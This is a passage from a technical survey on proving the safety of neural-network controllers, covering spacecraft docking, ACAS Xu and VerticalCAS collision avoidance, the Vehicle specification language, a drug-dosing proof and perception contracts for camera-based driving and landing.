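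For the proofs, they used neural networks for both the controller, with two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate, with two layers of 30. They trained both together until no training point violated the conditions. The verifier Marabou then searched all states for a violation. If it found one, the researchers added nearby points to the training data and trained again. The method produces a controller and its proof together, changing the controller along the way. An engineer who can't change the controller could retrain only the certificate, but might find that no valid certificate exists.

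Even this small problem was hard. The researchers tried starting squares that extended 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m from the centre in each direction, with five attempts for each and a limit of 12 hours. The plain method succeeded once in 25 attempts, on the smallest square. They then fixed $V$ at −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe states, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This worked for squares of up to 3 m, where two of the five attempts succeeded, but not for 4 or 5 m.

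Chaining certificates extends the docking range. The first controller docks from anywhere within 3 m. The next starts from within 5 m and only has to reach the region that the first certificate proved safe. Further controllers extend the range to 7, 9 and 11 m, and a simple program selects the controller for the current position. The chain of five took about 5.7 hours to train and prove.

The guarantee has no time limit, which is also its weakness. With the paper's values of $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the proof would allow the spacecraft up to 110 million steps to dock if $V$ never fell below −10. In simulation, controllers of similar size took 50 to 59 steps on average, far fewer than the proof allows. An engineer who needs docking within ten minutes would have to put that deadline into the property.

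*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), by the same group, compares methods on this docking problem. Reachability analysis gave no guarantee, while certificates proved both safety and liveness. K-induction, which proves that a property that holds for $k$ steps in a row also holds at the next, established liveness when the researchers had trained the network with verification in mind. These results do not cover the competition's version, where the spacecraft starts about 100 m or more away and the controller has two layers of 256 neurons.

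### The pilot in VerticalCAS

A closed-loop property includes assumptions about everything outside the software, and a small change in one of them can change whether the property holds. VerticalCAS, another problem in the competition, is an example. It is related to ACAS Xu, but it advises a pilot to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and issues a new advisory every second.

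The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the pilot's own aircraft, which is descending towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. After an advisory such as "do not descend", the pilot may accelerate upwards at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

The specification demands safety for every choice the pilot can make. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers also allow two simplified versions. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always picks the worst, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Sasaki and colleagues report these results from CORA and CROWN-Reach:

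| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | Verified | Violated |
| −25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At −22.5 ft/s, both columns have the same networks and starting positions and differ only in the assumed pilot. The effect of the pilot's acceleration can be calculated from the equations of motion for an intruder that starts 129 ft below, with the networks repeatedly issuing the advisory to stop descending. With the middle acceleration, the vertical separation after one, two and three seconds is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 ft. With the gentlest one, it is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 ft, which violates the property. The two accelerations differ by only $g/24$, or 1.3 ft/s².

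The tools therefore proved only that VerticalCAS is safe at −22.5 ft/s if the pilot always reacts with medium strength. The original specification covers every reaction, so the system fails it at −22.5 ft/s. Even a proof for the worst acceleration doesn't cover every reaction, because it considers only one choice each second. A different choice leads to a different state, in which the networks may give different advice.

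The time span is also an assumption. The aircraft start 25 s from losing horizontal separation, and the check ends after 10 s. A violation means that they are at nearly the same height with at least 15 s left before they lose horizontal separation, which is not yet a near collision. A verified result does not show that they pass each other safely.

### Near collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The strongest evidence against relying on properties of the network alone comes from ACAS Xu. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that aircraft following the advice of the 45 early networks do not collide. They made assumptions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face worse conditions,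 so it should at least be safe under these.

They worked backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed which states could have led to it one second earlier and kept those in which the networks would have given the required advisory. They then repeated the step from the states they had kept. If this reaches states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, then there is an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision. If every piece runs out of earlier states before reaching that distance, there is no such encounter.

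To make this feasible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. Each grid cell then needs only one run of the network, whatever the network's size or structure. Rounding changes the system slightly, so they replayed the suspected near collisions with the original networks and no rounding. Some were real, and the first usually turned up within a minute.

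In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind. The aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into danger, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

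Developers of such systems often run many simulated encounters with and without the system and compare the number of near collisions. A system can do well by this measure and still cause some near collisions. Random simulation also tends to miss rare cases. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. The average number of near collisions per batch was 17 with both aircraft at the same height, and 0.07 when they started at different heights and were closing vertically. In the random encounters at equal height, no aircraft flying faster than 452 ft/s had a near collision, but the backward search found a near collision at 882 ft/s.

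These are the same networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved properties such as Property 3. The proofs remain correct, but they concern single outputs, and a near collision results from a sequence of outputs. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) describes the same problem in conventional control software, where the effects of decisions that each look harmless can accumulate until the system fails. One of Bak and Tran's encounters lasts 159 s. With one of five advisories issued each second, an encounter of that length has about $10^{111}$ conceivable sequences of advisories. A list of rules about single advisories is unlikely to separate the safe sequences from the unsafe ones unless the rules are derived from how the aircraft move.

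Bak and Tran proved that if the pilot's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, no near collision is possible at the moments they check, which are one second apart. These speeds cover less than a fifth of the design range of 100 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft to benefit from it. Bak and Tran suggest that doing so could make certification easier.

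### What properties of the network still offer

A closed-loop analysis can show that a system fails but not which part is at fault. When a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder, the networks command a turn as soon as they can, so the cause may be the range at which the system activates. Bak and Tran propose a longer range, or an additional advisory instructing the pilot not to turn. A longer range would probably require retraining the networks, but more training on the present range might not help.

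In another encounter, the fault does seem to lie in how the networks handle their inputs. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle giving the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. An engineer can write a property of the network alone that requires the same advisory for any two inputs that differ only in whether this angle is −π or π. This is a 2-safety property, and a verifier can check it without an aircraft model. A violation would be a specific fault that developers could repair by retraining the network or encoding the angle differently.

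Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept some of this. They write that a specification of the learned component is useful for testing it, even if it is inexact, and suggest inferring one from the component's observed behaviour. They would also like tools to trace failures of the whole system and establish whether the learned component was responsible.

A proof about the network alone also still holds if the aircraft changes. If the manufacturer fits a new engine, the networks still treat −π and π alike, while a proof about the aircraft's motion must be redone with new equations. This independence is useful for finding faults, but the encounters found by Bak and Tran show that a proof about the network cannot replace a statement about where the aircraft go. Tuncali and colleagues suggest that results about a network could support a conclusion about the whole system if they come with suitable assumptions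 about its surroundings, but they add that such assumptions are difficult to obtain.

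## Deriving the network's property from a proof about the system

Tuncali and colleagues wanted assumptions under which a result about a network would support a conclusion about the whole system. One way to get them is to start from the system. An engineer proves that the plant and the conventional software are safe with any controller that has some property $\psi$, and a solver then checks whether the network has it. For the system $W(S(N))$ and its requirement $\Phi$, Daggitt and colleagues write the two obligations as

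$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall f : \; \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

Taking $f = N$ in the second statement gives $\Phi(W(S(N)))$. The proof of that statement doesn't depend on the network's internals, so after retraining only $\psi(N)$ needs checking again.

The argument for this split is that the two parts of the proof suit different tools. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) report in *Vehicle* that specialised solvers can verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof a person writes in it. It is poorly suited to verifying networks but works well for calculus and for induction over an unlimited number of steps, which extends the guarantee to all time.

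Reachability tools prove safety only over a limited number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues say the limit is usually a few hundred, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a newer closed-loop verifier that still defines safety over a fixed number of steps.

### The crosswind car

The car that a network steers through a crosswind is small enough to work through by hand. It drives along a straight road 6 m wide, and only its sideways motion matters. Time runs in steps. At step $t$, let $y_t$ be the car's position relative to the middle of the road, $v_t$ its sideways velocity, $w_t$ the wind speed and $r_t$ the sensor reading. The wind shifts by $d_t$, which is at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor is off by $e_t$, at most 0.25 in either direction. The network $f$ takes the latest two readings and outputs a change in velocity:

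$$
\begin{aligned}
w_{t+1} &= w_t + d_{t+1}\\
y_{t+1} &= y_t + v_t + w_{t+1}\\
r_{t+1} &= y_{t+1} + e_{t+1}\\
v_{t+1} &= v_t + f(r_{t+1}, r_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The requirement $\Phi$ is that $|y_t| \le 3$ at every step. The network's property $\psi$, with $x_0$ for the current reading and $x_1$ for the previous one, is

$$|x_0| \le 3.25 \,\wedge\, |x_1| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x_0, x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

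To see where this comes from, compare two successive moves. The car moves by $v_t + w_{t+1}$ in one step and by $v_{t-1} + w_t$ in the step before. The difference between the two moves is the network's output plus the latest wind shift, so

$$y_{t+1} = f(r_t, r_{t-1}) + 2y_t - y_{t-1} + d_{t+1}$$

The velocity and the wind speed, neither of which the sensor measures, have dropped out. Replacing each true position by its reading minus the sensor error gives

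$$y_{t+1} = \big[f(r_t, r_{t-1}) + 2r_t - r_{t-1}\big] - 2e_t + e_{t-1} + d_{t+1}$$

Each term has a limit:

| Source | Greatest contribution to the next position (m) |
|---|---|
| Network (the bracket) | 1.25 |
| Error in the current reading, counted twice | 0.5 |
| Error in the previous reading | 0.25 |
| Wind shift | 1 |
| Total | 3 |

So if the last two readings are within 3.25 of the middle of the road, the next position is within 3. The next reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies to the following step. The argument assumes that the car starts in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways velocity. The first shift moves it by at most 1, so the first reading is within 1.25.

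The 1.25 is therefore the error left for the network, since the road allows 3 m and the wind and the sensor account for 1.75 m. The expression $2x_0 - x_1$ is where the car would end up if it repeated its last move, and the network's output has to cancel it to within 1.25. With readings of 1.2 now and 0.8 before, the forecast is 1.6, so any output between −2.85 and −0.35 is acceptable. If the sensor error could reach 0.5 m, the network's allowance would fall to 0.5 m, and at a sensor error of two thirds of a metre it would be zero.

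This property would be hard to guess by looking at the network, and on its own it doesn't obviously describe safe behavior. Satisfying it also doesn't require a network. The formula $x_1 - 2x_0$ makes the bracket exactly zero, so one line of ordinary code would steer this car better than $\psi$ requires. The example shows how the method works, but it provides little evidence about whether the method works on controllers that people need to train.

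### Differential dynamic logic

The crosswind model moves in jumps. For plants that move continuously, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a logic whose formulas contain small programs that mix software steps with differential equations. A proof assistant called KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic. The main constructions are:

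| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $v := *$ | Give $v$ any value |
| $?Q$ | Continue only if $Q$ is true |
| $\{p' = v \;\&\; Q\}$ | Let $p$ change at rate $v$ for any length of time during which $Q$ stays true |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | Run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |
| $[\alpha]\,Q$ | $Q$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$ |

A deliberately oversimplified car, from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how to use them. The car has a position $p$ on a line and must keep it positive. Its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and runs at least once every $T$ seconds. The safety claim is

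$$T > 0 \wedge p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(v := *;\; ?(p + Tv > 0);\; t := 0;\; \{p' = v,\, t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T\}\big)^*\big]\; p > 0$$

The first two steps inside the loop are the control envelope. It describes every choice a safe controller may make without specifying which one it makes. Here, a velocity is acceptable if the car would still have a positive position after $T$ seconds. The remaining steps are the plant. The invariant is $p > 0$, and since the loop may repeat any number of times, the proof covers all time.

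Going from this proof to a property of a network takes two more steps. An existing method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula relating the state before a decision to the state after it. For this car, the formula is essentially $p + Tv^+ > 0$, where $v^+$ is the new velocity. The network only has to satisfy it in states that the invariant allows, so its property is

$$p > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p + T f(p) > 0$$

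Teuber and colleagues proved the general theorem behind this method, which they call VerSAILLE. If a verifier shows that the network satisfies "invariant implies monitor formula" for all inputs, the system stays safe for all time when the network replaces the envelope. The method needs no trained certificate, because the invariant comes from the proof about the envelope.

Realistic properties are harder to check. For cruise control behind a car at constant speed, the invariant requires a positive gap $d$ with $d \ge v^2/(2B)$, where $v$ is the relative speed and $B$ is the maximum braking deceleration. This is the gap the rear car needs to slow to the front car's speed without hitting it. The network must either brake fully or choose an acceleration that leaves a large enough gap at its next decision. Most verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot check this property, which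 contains $v^2$.

Teuber and colleagues therefore built a verifier, NCubeV, that encloses each curved constraint between straight segments and passes the resulting linear questions to an existing tool. Some of the counterexamples this tool returns exist only because of the approximation. To filter them out, NCubeV takes the region around each counterexample in which no ReLU switches. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can decide whether the region contains a real violation. The order of the work also affects the number of linear questions. For one aircraft network, splitting the property naively could produce 39 trillion, while NCubeV needed about 19,000.

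### What the derived properties revealed

The first cruise control network, with four layers of 64 neurons, chose an unsafe acceleration on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those choices led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of retraining, NCubeV proved in 124 s that the property held everywhere except at gaps of less than 0.08, which an emergency brake can handle.

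They gave the same problem to four closed-loop tools, restricted to 0.009% of the states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s. Every tool proved the cruise-control property in the yearly competition, but the cars there start about 80 m or more apart, whereas this test covers the whole invariant, including states in which only immediate full braking avoids a crash. Over-estimating the reachable states can't prove safety there, because any error pushes the estimate across the invariant's boundary. The parameters are also unrealistic. The analysis sets the strongest braking to 100, which in metres and seconds would be about ten times the acceleration due to gravity.

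For aircraft, they checked networks like those of VerticalCAS. They took the envelope from an earlier proof about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system under development for US aviation. With the intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, those that run after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". For each of the other six, NCubeV listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with violations. In one encounter, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network reverses this to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two safe networks don't make the system partly safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next. Those two also failed when the intruder could climb or descend.

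A third controller steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or nearly so, but it chose potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The simulator drew gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences almost never came up.

Prebet and colleagues modelled a network-controlled car in a single highway lane and proved an envelope safe for all time. For following another car, the envelope compares where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as any car can and the rear car braked only at its guaranteed minimum. If those rates were 8 and 5 m/s², for example, two cars doing 30 m/s would need 56 m and 90 m to stop, so the rear car would have to keep 34 m of clear road.

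Neither of the two trained networks satisfied the derived property. The first had 14,917 regions with violations. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started from states where a crash was avoidable and in which the front car braked hard. It had been trained in a simulator where the traffic rarely brakes hard. The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and was trained in traffic that often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, which suggested that there were no violations to find, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes. These counts don't measure how often the car would crash on a road, because the verifier picked the starting states.

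### The embedding gap

So far, $\psi$ has been a property of readings in metres. But the software in the crosswind car maps each reading from the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1 before passing it to the network, because networks train better on inputs of similar size. In general, an embedding function $e$ turns meaningful quantities into the network's input vector, and an unembedding function $u$ turns its output vector back into meaningful quantities. The system's controller is therefore $u \circ f \circ e$, which applies $e$ first, then the network $f$, then $u$.

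A solver works on $f$, so it needs a property $\xi$ of bare vectors. The proof now has three parts, which Daggitt and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper with different letters:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\forall h : \; \psi(h) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(h)))\\
&\forall g : \; \xi(g) \Rightarrow \psi(u \circ g \circ e)\\
&\xi(f)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first belongs in a proof assistant and the third in a solver. The second has to bridge the embedding gap, and neither tool does this well. Solvers can't handle arbitrary code in $e$ and $u$, and someone using a proof assistant would have to write $\xi$ by hand, which could involve tens of thousands of inputs for an image network.

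For the crosswind car, the translation is easy enough to do on paper. A reading $x$ becomes $z = (x + 4)/8$, so the limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting $x = 8z - 4$ into $\psi$, and writing $y$ for the network's output, turns the conclusion into

$$2.75 < y + 16z_0 - 8z_1 < 5.25$$

Nothing in this line suggests a road or a sensor, so even an expert on cars would not notice a mistyped number.

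Discrete inputs cause another problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input encoded as 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". An exact property would require the input to be 0 or 1, but each such "or" makes verification much slower, so people usually allow any value between 0 and 1 instead. The solver may then report a violation at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to either answer.

### Vehicle

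Before there was a tool for the middle step, an engineer had to write the property three times, for training, for the solver and for the proof assistant, and trust that the versions agreed. Vehicle is a language in which the engineer writes it once, in physical units, along with the embedding. The crosswind property can look like this:

```
@network
steer : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
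scale x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

inRange : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
inRange x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . inRange x =>
  -1.25 < steer (scale x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25
```

The exclamation mark selects an entry of a vector. The Vehicle compiler produces three outputs from this text. The first is a loss function for training, whose value grows as the network gets further from satisfying the property. The second is a pair of queries for the solver Marabou, one for each way of leaving the permitted range. The third is a proof-assistant file that declares the network as an unknown function and states the property in metres. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

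The proof assistant accepts $\xi(f)$ without checking it, so a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could make the whole theorem false. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou verified, so the proof no longer checks if someone retrains the network afterwards. Better protection may come from proof certificates, which are records of a solver's reasoning that a small program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou can write such certificates and that a checker exists in the prover Imandra, though its exact arithmetic makes it slow. Vehicle does not use these certificates yet.

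Vehicle and VerSAILLE have opposite strengths. Vehicle passes its queries to Marabou, which accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot handle the cruise-control or aircraft properties. NCubeV can, but Daggitt and colleagues note that people had to join its results to the KeYmaera X proofs by hand. According to their paper, which Teuber co-wrote, the two tools cannot yet be combined because NCubeV does not support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle would need to call it.

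### Four provers and a drug dose

Vehicle at first supported only the proof assistant Agda. By 2026 it also supported Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four. Adding each new prover took less than 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle. The four proofs matter because proof assistants differ in how much mathematics their libraries contain, though proving the same small theorem four times adds no confidence in the car. Agda's standard library doesn't have real numbers, so the Agda version uses fractions. The stored fingerprint currently works only in Agda and Rocq.

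Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus, and the researchers used them for a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The plant model treats the body as one volume of blood. After a dose $D$, the concentration rises and then falls:

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

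$V_d$ is the volume, and $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The peak comes at $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$. The requirement $\Phi$ is that the total concentration from all doses never exceeds a limit $C_{safe}$.

The difficulty is that doses overlap. Daggitt and colleagues deal with it by assuming that the interval between doses is at least $t^*$. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the next one arrives, so what is already in the blood can only decline. In the worst case, the old concentration stays where it is while the new dose peaks. If $c$ is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, the property is

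$$c + C(N(x),\, t^*) \le C_{safe}$$

The rest of the proof is by induction over the doses. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Marabou can't work with $t^*$ exactly because it can be irrational, so the property uses rational upper and lower bounds on the exponentials. The Rocq proof shows that these bounds are correct.

The researchers trained a network with layers of 128 and 64 neurons on this property, and Marabou verified that the network satisfies it. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for all time.

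The theorem rules out an overdose but does not ensure that the patient gets enough of the drug, since a network that never gives any also satisfies it. The Rocq part of the proof holds for any distinct positive $k_a$ and $k_e$, but Marabou checks the network for one pair of values at a time. Checking the network for a patient who absorbs the drug differently takes another run, and that patient's values must be known first.

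### Where the approach runs into trouble

The first requirement is a proof about the system without the network. For ACAS X, that proof already existed, and the aircraft study could reuse it. For the highway, Prebet and colleagues had to build one, even though single-lane driving is among the simplest traffic situations. Teuber and colleagues argue that control theory provides many known invariants and that tools can find some envelopes automatically. This helps with well-studied machines, but less so when engineers trained a controller because they had no good theory of the plant.

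Even with an envelope, the solver can be the bottleneck. The largest network NCubeV had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLUs, about half the number of neurons in the competition's docking controller.

A $\psi$ found by hand may also be stronger than safety requires. For example, suppose a crosswind network outputs exactly $x_1 - 2x_0$ when both readings are within 2, and arbitrary values otherwise. It adds no error of its own, so the car stays within 1.75 m of the middle and the readings stay within 2. The car never leaves the road, but the network can violate $\psi$ because $\psi$ also covers readings beyond 2, up to 3.25, which this car never produces.

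The derivation in fact gives a whole family of properties. For any positive $c$ up to 1.25, it is enough that

$$|f(x_0, x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < c \quad \text{whenever both readings are within } c + 2$$

A network that fails with $c = 1.25$ may pass with $c = 0.5$, where the tolerance is tighter but the range of readings is smaller. So a failed check shows that this particular proof doesn't work, and an engineer still has to find out whether the system is unsafe. In the highway study, for example, the first network's 14,917 regions yielded 3,593 crashes in simulation, even with the front car braking hard.

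Flaws in the plant model are the hardest to see from inside the proof, because everything else in the proof assumes the model is right. The crosswind theorem limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets. After 100 steps, the wind speed could be 100, and the theorem would still hold because the car's sideways velocity in the model can grow to match, which is impossible for a real car.

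Prebet and colleagues ran into a mismatch of this kind before they had verified anything. In the written specification of their highway problem, the "brake" action slows the car. In the accompanying simulator, "brake" lowers the car's target speed by one level, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. A proof based on the written specification doesn't cover that car, so they reconfigured the simulator and trained new networks. They also found crashes that their theorem rules out, in which the car had braked as hard as it could. The ones they examined disappeared when the simulator took smaller time steps. The error in those cases was in the simulator rather than the model, but they admit that it isn't always clear which of the two to believe.

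The approach also requires that someone can write down $\psi$, which the 2024 *Vehicle* paper concedes is hard in computer vision. The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.25 m. If the sensor is itself a network that reads camera images, someone has to prove that the network meets this bound.

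## Contracts for perception

A solver cannot check a bound like the crosswind car's 0.25 m on a network that reads camera images, because no formula defines the set of all images taken 1 m left of the lane's centre, in any light and on any road surface. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic et al., 2021) therefore leaves images out of the specification.

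An image depends on the true state $x$ and on the environment $e$, such as the lighting and the road markings, so the network's output does too. We write this output as $p(x,e)$. The specification limits how far $p(x,e)$ may be from the true value in each state, and it doesn't need to describe the image.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, named such a specification a perception contract. In its simplest form, it is a function $M$ that gives a set of permitted reports for each true state. Let $I$ be an invariant, $E$ the stated range of environments, $g$ the controller and $F$ the plant model, which computes the next state. The contract has to meet two conditions:

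$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Conformance:} \quad & \forall x \in I,\; e \in E: \; p(x,e) \in M(x)\\
\text{Correctness:} \quad & \forall x \in I,\; z \in M(x): \; F(x, g(z)) \in I
\end{aligned}
$$

If the system starts in $I$, conformance ensures that the first report is in $M(x)$, and correctness then ensures that the next state is in $I$. The same argument applies to every later step. This is the compositional rule from the crosswind proof, applied to a perception network. A solver can check correctness because it involves only the controller, the plant model and $M$, which all have formulas. Conformance depends on how the world produces images, and Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove it formally.

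Loosening the contract makes one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. A contract that permits every report is certain to include the network's actual reports, but no controller could be safe under it.

### How much heading error a lane can tolerate

The car in the 2021 study makes a good example. It drives at 2.8 m/s and updates its steering every 0.1 s. Let $y$ be its distance to the left of the lane's centre in metres and $\theta$ the angle by which it points left of the lane's direction. The controller receives the reports $\hat y$ and $\hat\theta$ and sets the steering angle $\delta$, which cannot exceed 35° either way:

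$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta &= -\hat\theta - \arctan(0.45\,\hat y / 2.8)\\
y' &= y + 0.28 \sin(\theta + \delta)\\
\theta' &= \theta + 0.16 \sin\delta
\end{aligned}
$$

Take as the invariant that the car stays within 1.2 m of the centre and within 15° of the lane's direction. Suppose that the network reports the position correctly but reports a heading that is too far right by $\Delta$, so that $\hat\theta = \theta - \Delta$. The controller then steers too far left. Writing $a(y)$ for $\arctan(0.161\,y)$, we get

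$$\theta + \delta = \Delta - a(y), \qquad \delta = \Delta - \theta - a(y)$$

At the left edge, $a(1.2)$ is 10.9°, so the car leaves the permitted strip if $\Delta$ is greater than that. The limit is tighter for a car at the right edge that already points 15° to the left. In that state, $\delta = \Delta - 4.1°$, so a heading error above 4.1° turns the car further left, past 15°. By symmetry, the same limits apply to errors in the other direction. A contract with one limit for all states can therefore allow a heading error of at most 4.1°. If the position report may also be off by 0.2 m, the limit drops to 2.3°.

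A contract that depends on the state can be much more generous:

| Position | Heading | Largest permitted error to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Along the lane | No limit |
| 1.2 m left | Along the lane | 10.9° |
| 1.2 m right | 15° to the left | 4.1° |

The first row has no limit because even full steering moves the car only 0.16 m sideways and turns it 5° before the next image.

The choice of invariant matters just as much. If we instead require that the distance from the centre never grow, which is one of the invariants Hsieh and colleagues tried, the permitted error is $a(|y|)$. This is 9.1° at 1 m, 0.9° at 0.1 m and zero at the centre, where the first contract tolerated any error.

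### Building a contract from data

A real network misjudges position and heading together, with errors that differ from state to state. Hsieh and colleagues build the contract as follows:

1. Take a controller that is safe with perfect perception, and an invariant that proves it.
2. Divide the states into cells, for example 0.3 m wide and 3° of heading deep.
3. Collect at least 300 labelled images per cell, run the network on them, and fit a linear function from the true values to the reported ones. This function gives the centre of $M(x)$, so it absorbs any systematic bias.
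4. Find the report closest to that centre that would make the controller break the invariant from some state in the cell. Set the radius of $M(x)$ just below that distance.
5. Put the contract into the C code of the controller and the car model, and verify the result with CBMC, a checker for C programs.
6. Run the network on new images and count how many reports fall inside $M(x)$.

The first five steps establish correctness, and the sixth measures conformance. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, processed simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Over 90% of the reports fell inside the contract in the best cells, but hardly any did in cells near the centre of the lane. All the invariants in this study required some measure of tracking error never to grow, so the permitted radius shrinks towards zero where the car is already well placed, as in the example.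 Smaller cells raised conformance, because the worst state in a cell determines the radius for the whole cell.

Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant so that the tracking error may grow as long as it stays below a threshold. They also replaced the round sets with logical formulas that a program learns over repeated rounds. A learner proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs of true and reported values in the data. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the contract is too loose, and the learner must exclude that pair in the next round.

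Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images and divided the states into 40 regions. In 30 regions, every report in the training data preserved the relaxed invariant, and in the other ten, some did not. The method found a contract for each of the 40 regions with the car driving at 2.5 to 3 m/s. One covers cars 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre that point slightly back towards it. When the heading and distance errors add up to less than 0.163, it permits a heading error of up to 0.132 rad (7.6°) in the direction that steers the car away from the centre. This is only part of the contract, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such formulas by hand.

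They then simulated 800 drives of 20 s each to test whether the contracts could distinguish harmless reports from harmful ones. With the relaxed invariant, the more detailed contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the reports in the 30 good regions and 88.6% in the other ten.

Even the correctness half has a gap here, because the researchers accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples, which sometimes happened because of rounding and approximated trigonometric functions. They acknowledge that this is not a proof. In the ten bad regions, violations of the invariant can be found without new data. When the car is at the edge of the road with its camera facing away from the lane, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. A contract for such a region describes which reports would be safe, which is useful for testing, but the network does not satisfy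 it.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Sometimes no contract is both loose enough for the network and tight enough for safety over the full range of environments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, respond by narrowing the range. They start from the network's errors: regression gives the centre of $M(x)$, and the radius is large enough to hold a chosen share of the sampled reports. A reachability tool then computes where the system can go under this contract, with three possible outcomes:

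- If the reachable set stays within the required region, the contract is correct for these environments.
- If it lies entirely outside the region at some moment, the algorithm returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
- If it lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes environments in which the perception errors are large, and learns a new contract from the rest.

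In the main case study, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away at 10 m/s. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The two environment parameters are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

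After 12 refinements, the algorithm had a contract that kept the reachable set inside the boxes, and 92.4% of 40,000 sampled reports conformed to it. The refinements had removed most of the very dark and very bright conditions, along with a patch of nearly normal ambient light in which glare from the sun hid the key points. In another patch, the sun made up for weak ambient light and the system worked. An engineer would have had trouble guessing the shape of the remaining region, and it is arguably the most useful result of the study.

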